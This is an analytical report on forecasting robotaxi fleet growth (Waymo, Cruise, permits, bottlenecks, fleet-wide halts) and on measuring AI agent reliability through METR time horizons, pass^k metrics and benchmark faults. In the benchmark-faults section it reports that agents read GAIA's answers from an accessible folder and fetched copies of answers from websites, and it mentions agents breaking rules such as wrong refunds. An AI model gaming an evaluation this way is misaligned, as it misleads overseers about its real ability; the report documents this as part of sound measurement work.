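In late 2022, Cruise offered paid driverless rides, held a state permit to charge for them, had only one reported collision in a quarter and was gaining riders rapidly. If a forecaster had started at 30% and treated these as four independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the estimate would have risen to 87%. With eight such signals, it would have reached 99%.

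It is a mistake to count signals that depend on each other as separate evidence. Cruise could not legally charge for driverless rides without the permit, so the permit and the paid rides were nearly one signal, and the growth in rides depended on both. All three followed from a judgement by Cruise and its regulators that the cars were safe enough. If that judgement was wrong, all three signals could be wrong.

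To avoid this, the forecaster should ask how many times more common the second signal is among successes than among failures, counting only companies that have already shown the first. Suppose that, among companies with paid driverless rides, 90% of the successes and 75% of the failures also had an unrestricted permit. The permit's ratio is then only 1.2, so if the first signal has raised the chance of success from 30% to 46%, the permit raises it to 51%. Treating the permit as another independent signal with a ratio of 2 would have given 63%.

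These rates are very uncertain because there are so few cases. All four companies that grew had removed their supervisors, as had one of the three that closed. If the signal were worthless, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that all four successes were among the five companies that had it. The raw rates, 100% and 33%, give a ratio of 3. A common correction for small samples adds two imaginary companies to each group, one with the signal and one without. This changes the rates to 83% and 40% and lowers the ratio to 2.1, about the same as in the worked example.

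One more company, Zoox, could change this result noticeably. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. If it closes without growing, the corrected ratio falls to 1.7, which would raise a 30% prior only to 42%. Even these figures are probably too favourable, because the ranking uses the same seven companies to choose the signals and to judge how well they work.

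## Estimating how fast deployment grows after crossing

A forecaster who expects rapid growth still has to estimate how fast deployment will grow and where it will level off. One method is to fit a curve to past deployment. Another is to list what a company needs in order to deploy more, and estimate how soon it can get each thing.

### Three growth curves

The simplest curve is exponential growth:

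*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(*rt*)

Here *N*₀ is the starting number and *r* is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/*r*, so a fleet with *r* = 0.693 a year doubles every year. The curve has no upper limit, so it can describe only the early part of growth.

The logistic curve adds a ceiling, *K*:

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *A* e^(−*rt*)), where *A* = (*K* − *N*₀)/*N*₀

While *N* is small compared with *K*, growth is almost exponential at rate *r*. The number added each year peaks when *N* reaches half of *K*, then falls.

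Frank Bass proposed a third model in 1969, based on how people decide to buy something new:

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* + *qN*/*K*)(*K* − *N*)

*K* − *N* is the number of potential users who have not yet adopted. Each has a chance *p* per year of adopting independently, plus a chance *qN*/*K* that rises as others adopt. If *p* is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve. If *q* is zero, growth is fastest at launch, so the curve has no S-shape.

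Sultan, Farley and Lehmann averaged 213 published estimates in 1990 and found *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. New adoptions peak after ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years, which is 6.2 years at those values. If *p* is only 0.003, the peak comes after 12.6 years, about twice as long, and *p* is hard to measure at launch.

The Bass model suits the number of passengers better than the number of cars, because a few companies decide how many cars to buy.

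### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose a fleet grows from 1,000 cars to about 4,000 in two years. The table compares two logistic curves that fit this growth, one with a ceiling of 20,000 cars and *r* = 0.777, and the other with a ceiling of a million cars and *r* = 0.693.

| Year | Ceiling of 20,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,055 | 1,998 |
| 2 | 3,988 | 3,988 |
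| 4 | 10,820 | 15,764 |
| 6 | 16,959 | 60,207 |
| 10 | 19,841 | 506,179 |

After ten years one curve is 25 times the other, but in the first two years they differ by at most about 3%. Real counts are not accurate enough to distinguish the curves that early. For example, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars, a spread of 12%.

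Data from after the halfway point help more, but only if the ceiling doesn't change. A logistic curve through Waymo's California trips for September 2024, 2025 and 2026 levels off at about 1.7 million a month. If the last figure had been 20% higher, the curve would have leveled off at 2.5 million. The curve also assumes a fixed market, but California had just allowed Waymo into 13 more counties.

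It is usually better to estimate the ceiling separately, from the number of trips people take and the share robotaxis could win at a given price. Forecasters can then use the growth data to estimate the speed.

### When sales take off

Golder and Tellis studied the start of the curve in *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), using sales histories of 31 household durables that succeeded in the United States. They defined takeoff as the first year in which sales growth passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for products with small sales, which can easily double without the product taking off.

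They then fitted a hazard model, in which the chance of takeoff in year *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) e^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline chance of takeoff that depends on the product's age, *x* is the set of predictors and *β* is their weights. Price and market penetration were strong predictors. A 1% price cut raised the chance of takeoff by about 4.2%, so a 10% cut would raise it by about half, for example from 10% a year to 15%.

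The 16 products launched after the Second World War took an average of six years to take off. By then their price had fallen to 63% of its starting level and 1.7% of the market had bought one. The model's forecasts were off by an average of 1.9 years when made at launch and 1.2 years when made a year ahead.

That accuracy is useful, but the sample includes only successes, as does Bento and Wilson's study of energy technologies. The choice of reference class also matters a great deal, since those energy technologies took a median of 20 years to reach 2.5% of their market.

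The model probably applies better to self-driving systems that people buy for their own cars than to robotaxis. Waymo's surge in 2024 came when it stopped rationing rides, and it could have happened without any change in price.

### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

DiMauro reported in October 2026 that Waymo planned to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

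The time needed for each doubling is the period divided by log₂ of the growth multiple.

| Period | Cars | Doubling time | Cars added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to October 2026 | 1,500 to 4,000 | 12 months | 34 |
| October to December 2026 (goal) | 4,000 to 8,000 | 2.4 months | 380 |
| During 2027 (goal) | 8,000 to 20,000 | 9 months | 230 |
| October 2026 to December 2027 (whole plan) | 4,000 to 20,000 | 6 months | 260 |

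If the fleet keeps doubling every 12 months, it will have about 9,200 cars at the end of 2027, less than half the goal. Recent growth has been slower. The fleet already had nearly 4,000 cars in June, so even at Herger's upper figure of 4,500 in October, it would be doubling only about every two years. To be on course for 8,000, Waymo would need more than 6,000 cars by early December.

The interim goal is less surprising than its doubling time suggests, because Waymo has already arranged for most of the vehicles. Herger relays a press report that Waymo plans to import 5,100 vehicles from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr by the end of 2026. Waymo fits these with its own sensors and calls them Ojais. It had roughly 3,000 vehicles earlier in the year, before the Ojai began carrying passengers, so the imports would bring the total to about 8,000. The goal may therefore mostly reflect planned deliveries.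 A delivered vehicle still needs sensors, a depot and passengers before it adds to the service.

### A forecast from bottlenecks

Extrapolating a doubling time assumes that whatever limited growth in the past will loosen at the same rate. The alternative is to estimate each limit separately:

cars in service = the lowest of (vehicles available, depot capacity, cars permitted, cars the staff can support, cars that demand can fill)

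Each limit has to be in the same unit, here the number of cars. Raising any limit except the lowest has no effect.

| Limit | What 20,000 cars would need | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 16,000 more | 5,100 Zeekrs due by the end of the year |
| Depots and charging | About 80 more depots, at 200 cars each | About 200 cars at one San Francisco depot |
| Permits | Over 8,000 square miles, at the present density of cars | About 1,600 square miles in service in September |
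| Remote assistants | About 470 on duty | About 70 on duty for 3,000 cars |
| Demand | 2.5 million rides a week, at 18 per car per day | About 500,000 in spring |

Money doesn't appear to be limiting fleet growth. Herger gives an estimated cost of $98,000 to $115,000 per Ojai, compared with $200,000 for the older Jaguar. At that price, 16,000 more Ojais would cost $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. According to Claims Journal, Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October and raised $16 billion in equity earlier in the year.

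Vehicle supply could become the limit on growth in 2027. Jaguar stopped making Waymo's older model in December 2024. The US government bans imports of Chinese cars that contain connected or autonomous software, and charges a 127.5% tariff on those without it. Waymo also plans to use the Hyundai Ioniq 5, but Herger says observers have spotted very few. The Zeekr deliveries account for the first 8,000 cars, and the source of the other 12,000 is less clear.

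The depot figure is rough. *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026* (Herger, 2026) reports a count of about 200 vehicles there one afternoon. Other cars based at the depot were presumably out, and new depots may be larger, so 80 depots is probably an overestimate. But even 40 depots would mean opening almost three a month. Depots also take time to build and connect to the grid, so a forecaster can look for them in planning applications long before they open.

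Stumpf points out that Waymo also needs more remote operators. Hiring enough to keep about 400 on duty at all times is a sizeable job, but much easier than finding 16,000 vehicles. Cleaning and charging staff will have to grow roughly in line with the fleet unless Waymo automates their work.

Demand looks like the tightest limit. Rides in California recently grew 1.5-fold a year. If national rides grow at that rate from their March 2026 level, they will reach about a million a week by the end of 2027, enough to fill 8,000 cars at the present rate of use. If rides double every year, they will reach 1.7 million a week and fill about 13,000 cars. Waymo could deploy more cars than that, but each would carry fewer passengers. It may already have begun adding cars faster than demand requires, since Hubbard notes that the fleet kept growing through every disruption, including those that reduced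 rides.

This estimate may be too low. Past rides reflect whichever limit was lowest at the time, so they may understate how many people want a ride. Lower fares or new cities could also make demand grow faster. Still, 8,000 to 13,000 cars is a more defensible forecast than 20,000, and the range includes the 9,200 cars implied by the past doubling time.

A company plan also tends to depend on every limit rising on schedule. If each of five independent limits has an 80% chance of allowing 20,000 cars by the deadline, the chance that all five do is only 33%. The real chance would be somewhat higher because the limits are not fully independent. Strong demand, for example, makes it easier both to raise money and to order vehicles. The plan is still more likely to fail than any single part of it.

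### California's approval delay

Permits limited part of Waymo's service more than anything else did for much of 2026. California's motor vehicle department approved the Ojai vehicle and the larger territory 266 days before the state's utilities commission accepted Waymo's passenger safety plan and let it charge for the new service.

The California Public Utilities Commission's decision letter shows where the time went:

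| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Waymo prepares and files its application | 68 |
| Commission staff review it, then ask for more information | 93 |
| Waymo replies | 14 |
| Commission staff review the reply and approve | 91 |

About a quarter of the wait passed before Waymo filed anything. For its two previous expansions, it had filed within nine days of the motor vehicle department's approval.

The commission approved those two expansions in 42 and 54 days, so a forecaster relying on them would have expected a decision in March. The commission's rules were a better guide to the possible delay. Insurance Journal explained during an earlier application that staff have 30 days for a first review, can then suspend an application for up to 120 days, and can extend the suspension by another 180. The process could therefore take up to 330 days, and it actually took 198.

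A suspension is weak evidence of a long delay, though. The California Public Utilities Commission describes suspensions as common and says they don't affect a company's existing permits. In 2024 it suspended a Waymo application until June but approved it on 1 March. In 2026 it suspended another until 27 June, then extended the suspension to 25 September.

Opposition doesn't explain the difference either. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee protested in 2026, but the 2024 application also drew protests. The new vehicle, the much larger area and the San Francisco power cut are more plausible causes. The transit agency cited the power cut in its protest, and the power cut may have prompted the staff's questions about disruptions.

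While Waymo waited, almost 1,000 new Ojai vehicles sat in Arizona, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). Someone forecasting from vehicle deliveries alone would have expected faster growth that summer.

The two parts of the permit then had different effects. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reported that the vans opened to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only five days after the approval. The Phoenix release did not need California's permission, so Waymo may also have been waiting for other things. By 7 October, the San Francisco depot had 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars.

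The service area grew more slowly. Service in San Diego began with about 50 square miles in September. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities, including Los Angeles's South Bay and San Diego's La Jolla, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. After the commission removed one limit on growth, the pace depended on the next most restrictive one. Electrek had warned in August that expansion would first require depots, charging, mapping and remote support.

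### One fault can stop a whole fleet

Regulators can also tighten permits. On 11 November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

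The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in six months, and construction zones were involved both times.

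Cars running the same software can fail together, much as Baidu's did in Wuhan. Suppose each of 4,000 human drivers independently has a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day. About 40 will make one each day, and the number will almost never exceed 60. Now suppose a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis has a 1% daily chance of a fault that affects every car. The fleet also averages 40 failures a day, but they all happen on the one day in 100, on average, when every car fails. Only the robotaxi fleet is likely to lose its permit overnight.

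An operator can reduce this risk by releasing new software to a few cars first. That helps with faults that appear quickly, but not with faults that appear only in rare situations that none of the first cars encounters.

### Growth with and without stops

To include such events, a forecaster needs to estimate how often they happen and how long they last. The main companies have perhaps 10 to 15 combined years of driverless operation, and two of them, Cruise and Baidu, have had to stop a large service. That suggests a yearly chance of roughly 13% to 20% per company, although two events are too few to give a reliable rate. Baidu's stop in Wuhan lasted four months, and Cruise never recovered.

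The simulation below starts with 4,000 cars and makes these assumptions:

- The fleet doubles every 12 months while the service is running.
- Each year has a 20% chance of one stop, whatever happened in earlier years.
- A stop lasts six months, during which the fleet doesn't grow. Growth then resumes at its old rate.
- In the last version, one stop in four closes the service permanently.

There are few enough possible outcomes to calculate their probabilities exactly, without random draws.

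| | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No stops | 32,000 cars | 128,000 cars |
| With six-month stops: chance of at least one | 49% | 67% |
| With six-month stops: median | 32,000 | 90,500 |
| With six-month stops: average | 26,700 | 94,700 |
| With some permanent closures: average | 23,800 | 78,200 |
| With some permanent closures: chance of closure | 14% | 23% |

A temporary stop delays the whole growth curve by six months, so at every later date the fleet is 29% smaller than it would have been without the stop. Averaged over many years, stops at this rate lengthen the doubling time only from 12 months to about 13. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the growth rate, so temporary stops matter little to a long forecast. Permanent closures matter more because the closed fleet never resumes growing.

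Stops matter much more to a forecast with a near deadline. If the chance of a stop is 20% a year, Waymo has about a 24% chance of one before the end of 2027. A six-month stop would leave it about eight months to grow fivefold, so it would have to double every three and a half months.

Some of the assumptions are harsh, because Waymo could keep receiving vehicles during a stop and catch up quickly by deploying them all afterwards. Others are lenient, because regulators might restrict its growth for a time. A partial halt, such as the one on freeways, belongs in the bottleneck forecast instead, as a temporary cut in permitted territory and demand.

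The most doubtful assumption is that the yearly chance of a stop stays at 20% as the fleet grows. If the incidents that trigger stops happen at a constant rate per mile, a fleet that doubles every year has twice as many of them each year. The chance of a stop would then rise from 20% in the first year to 36% in the second and 59% in the third. To keep it at 20%, the operator would have to halve that rate every year.

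## Measuring how reliable AI agents are

A robotaxi's exposure is easy to count in miles, because miles within a given city are much alike, but an AI agent's exposure is counted in tasks, which vary enormously in difficulty. Fixing a typo and rebuilding a billing system each count as one task, so an agent's success rate means little without a measure of how hard the tasks were. The best-known measure is how long the tasks take a person.

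### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an agent should complete successfully half the time.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for each task. It runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

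The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less.

An agent with a 50% success rate overall can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew in advance which tasks it would reliably complete could use it much more safely than one who knew only the 50% rate. But six successes in six runs are weak evidence of reliability, since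 they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

### The latest figures

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is presumably the 50% horizon, which would make it about 40 hours.

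Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The first estimate was about seven months, and METR (2026) found 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) got about six months in *BRIDGE* with a different method. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and used METR's human completion times only to convert difficulty into hours.

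The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was uncertain because the model solved most of the tasks, leaving few that could distinguish it from a better model, and because the time a human would need for many of the longest tasks was only a guess. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or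 13 months of progress at the latest rate. The November update added much longer tasks, which should let METR measure longer horizons, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for people who failed the tasks and for tasks that few people tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed were unusually fast or slow. At the current rate, an error that large would shift a forecast by only about four months.

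### From 50% to 99%

Few firms would let an agent work without review if it failed half the time, so a forecaster needs the horizon at 99% or higher. METR does not publish one. It says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks or a small change of method could also alter the result considerably. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

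In the meantime, a forecaster has to extrapolate, and the answer depends on the formula. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*T*)

This is the earlier formula for a car that drives *n* miles without a failure, written with a half-life instead of a mean. Solving it for the task length at which the success rate is *p* gives *t* = *T* log₂(1/*p*). For a 16-hour (960-minute) horizon and a 99% success rate, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so *t* is about 14 minutes.

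METR's logistic model uses the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, the slope. The log odds are 0 at 50% success and 1.39 at 80%, and GPT-5's horizons at those two success rates are 2.45 doublings apart, so its slope is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.6. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1 and the log odds are 4.60. Dividing 4.60 by 0.6 gives 7.7 doublings, and halving a 50% horizon of 960 minutes 7.7 times gives a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes.

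| Success rate | Constant hazard | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 1.6 | 3.2 hours | 2.3 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 6.1 | 5 minutes | 7.7 |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 9.4 | 20 seconds | 11.5 |

An agent that completes two days' work (16 hours) half the time may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the tasks the agent can handle tenfold under constant hazard and about 14-fold under the logistic model. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the 99% horizon will reach 16 hours about 22 to 28 months after the 50% horizon does.

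Under the same assumptions, the mean number of tasks between failures would double 2.9 to 3.3 times a year on short tasks that the agent already does well. The fitted rate of reliability growth for Tesla's supervised driving system was about one doubling a year.

GPT-5's results fit the logistic model better than the constant-hazard model, which would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above the measured 25. But the logistic extrapolation is very sensitive to the slope. For a 16-hour horizon, raising the slope from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the 99% horizon from under 2 minutes to 10 minutes.

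The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Both extrapolated 99% horizons, 5 and 14 minutes, fall within that 2 to 30 minute range. If tasks that take humans 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for an agent, a tiny change in the required success rate could move its horizon from one to the other.

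### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested constant hazard more directly by varying the number of steps in a task. The study used nine models and four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping several account balances through a series of transactions. Each step depended on the one before, and a program checked the results. If every step has the same chance *r* of going right, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*H*. That formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed near 100% up to a certain length and then dropped sharply.

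Mittal argues that the hazard nevertheless rises during a run, because the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so this share would fall even if the chance of a first mistake never changed. A proper test would use only runs with no earlier mistakes to measure the chance of a mistake at each step.

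One task, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, gave more convincing results. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs. With a constant hazard, it would have succeeded in 76% of sixteen-step runs, but it succeeded in only 13%. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 20% of eight-step runs, which under the same assumption implies 45% of four-step runs, but it succeeded in every four-step run. Each percentage appears to come from only about 15 runs, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

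If the hazard rises during a task, an AI is more likely to succeed at short tasks than Ord's formula suggests. METR's data suggest the opposite, because GPT-5's 80% horizon was shorter than a constant hazard predicts. This is probably because METR's curve mixes many kinds of task. Some short tasks are very hard for an AI and some long ones are easy, so average success changes more slowly with length than it would for any one kind. Mittal's results, pooled across models and tasks, also show a slow change. The log odds of success fell by 0.44 with each doubling of the number of steps, close to the 0.6 in METR's data.

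Mixing also makes an average rate misleading. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The 42% presumably comes from averaging over models and tasks, some of which almost never failed.

So the logistic model is the better guide for a firm with a varied workload. A firm that wants an agent for one kind of job should measure success at several lengths of that job, including some longer than it plans to use, in case success drops sharply just beyond the planned range. Mittal's tasks were artificial and the models were old or small by late 2026 standards, so the study is better evidence of how success declines as tasks get longer than of where current agents begin to fail.

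### Succeeding once or every time

An average success rate cannot show whether an agent will do the same task correctly tomorrow. Researchers therefore run each task *k* times and report two figures. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once. The second, pass^k, is the share that it completes every time. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chances are

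1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for at least one success, and *p*^*k* for success every time

The table compares two invented agents that both succeed in 80% of runs.

| | 80% chance on every task | Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Succeeds in all five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the agent until the tests pass, so pass@k is the relevant figure. A firm that lets an agent issue refunds can't rely on retries in this way, so it should look at pass^k.

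Even a strong agent can solve far fewer tasks reliably than it solves some of the time. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

The last row of the table shows outcome consistency, a score from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs on a task, its score is (2*p̂* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half its runs. But with only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will score 0.2 on average, so the measure slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents.

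### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and asked each agent how confident it was. From the results, they calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

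| Group | What it measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, similar actions and similar costs | Little |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Already high, except for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better on average, but often no better at picking out its failures |
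| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does | Fewer violations |

Their overall score is the average of the first three groups. They found that it improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose a great deal. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

"Reliability" has a different meaning in this score than elsewhere in this report. An agent that fails every task in the same way gets full marks for consistency. If reliability means how rarely a system fails, then accuracy is a measure of it, and accuracy did improve. Among the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate succeeded on 17% of tasks (a failure every 1.2 tasks) and the most accurate on 80% (a failure every five). The most accurate agent is much more useful, but its success rate is still below one nine, or 90%.

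The finding held when the team added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA those two scored no better overall than their predecessors. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra.

One objection to a separate reliability score is that capable models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is certain only for an agent that never fails, and that two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. The tracker's figures partly support both sides. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the overall score is 0.92, so accuracy predicts the score well. But the score rises by only about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy.

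Most of that correlation comes from predictability, partly because of how predictability is calculated. It uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the result. An agent that claimed to be certain of success every time would score exactly its accuracy. The three most accurate agents succeeded on 79% to 80% of tasks and scored 0.80 or 0.81, so their confidence estimates were hardly more useful than a claim of certainty. Such estimates would be little help to a firm that hopes to review only the work an agent is unsure about.

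Accuracy predicts consistency poorly. The correlation between them is only 0.54, and two agents with accuracy of about 50% had outcome consistency of 0.55 and 0.67. The objection is therefore fair for the overall score but not for consistency.

The safety figures come closest to what an operator needs for the cost threshold, because they count harmful failures separately. The six agents with the highest overall scores broke a rule in 1% to 6% of tasks. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, another AI model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

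### How many tasks a 99.9% claim needs

By the rule of three, an agent must complete 3,000 tasks without a failure to show a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. If it fails once, it needs about 4,740 tasks, and current benchmarks are far too small for either test.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest success rate that a perfect record could show |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, as Fithian analysed it | 228 | 98.7% |
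| GAIA | 165 | 98.2% |
| τ-bench, tasks without known errors | 26 | 89% |

Repeating the same tasks shows how consistent an agent is on them, but gives little evidence about how it would do on others. An agent could complete the 26 τ-bench tasks 115 times each, for about 3,000 runs, and still fail on a 27th kind of request.

Building a large enough benchmark is easiest for short tasks. Having one expert attempt each of 3,000 five-minute tasks would take 250 hours. The same number of 16-hour tasks would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work. Anyone who wants to show 99.9% reliability on long tasks will probably have to count failures in real use, as robotaxi companies do.

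### Faulty tests

A benchmark with errors cannot measure very high reliability, however many tasks it has. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the answer key. If those errors caused correct work to fail on all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full set of 50.

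Much smaller benchmark error rates matter once agents are good. If 1% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct answers, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks will appear to fail 1.1% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 will appear to fail 1.01% of the time. The second agent is ten times more reliable, but the benchmark would barely distinguish them. Even with only three faulty tasks in 3,000, a perfect agent's results would support a claim of only about 99.7% reliability.

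Other faults make agents look better than they are. The Princeton team found that GAIA's answers were in a folder the agents could access. In many cases, agents also went straight to websites that held copies of the answers. The team blocked both routes before producing its final results. Anyone using a benchmark to show 99.9% reliability would have to inspect both the failures and a good share of the successes.

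### Test tasks and real work

A benchmark also has an operating domain. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and results a program can check. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

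*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of this gap from figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, horizons projected from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated METR's horizons from another index of model ability, and each company measured its work in its own way. If the gap is real and stays constant, performance on real work lags the benchmark by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark, and the lag will be longer.

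## Forecasting when AI agents will run without review

Software companies usually ask a second person to review a code change before it goes into the product. A programmer submits the change with a description, together called a pull request, and a colleague comments on it, asks for fixes or approves it. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer's job resembles a safety driver's, so the steps used for vehicles can help estimate when companies will release agents' changes without review.

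### The threshold for one code change

Suppose a review takes an engineer 20 minutes and costs $30, and a fault that reaches the product costs $2,000 to find and repair. By the cost rule for removing a supervisor, review costs more than it saves once it prevents a fault in fewer than 30/2,000, or 1.5%, of changes. If such a fault costs $200,000, perhaps because it exposes customers' data, the threshold is 0.015%, or about one change in 6,700.

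These rates include only faults that automated tests and any AI review miss but a human reviewer would catch.

The costs in the table are invented. The last column shows the number of faultless changes needed to demonstrate the required rate, calculated using the rule of three.

| Type of change | Cost of an escaped fault | Review stops paying below | Faultless changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on an internal page | $200 | 15% | 20 |
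| Ordinary feature | $2,000 | 1.5% | 200 |
| Billing calculation | $20,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| Login or payment security | $200,000 | 0.015% | 20,000 |

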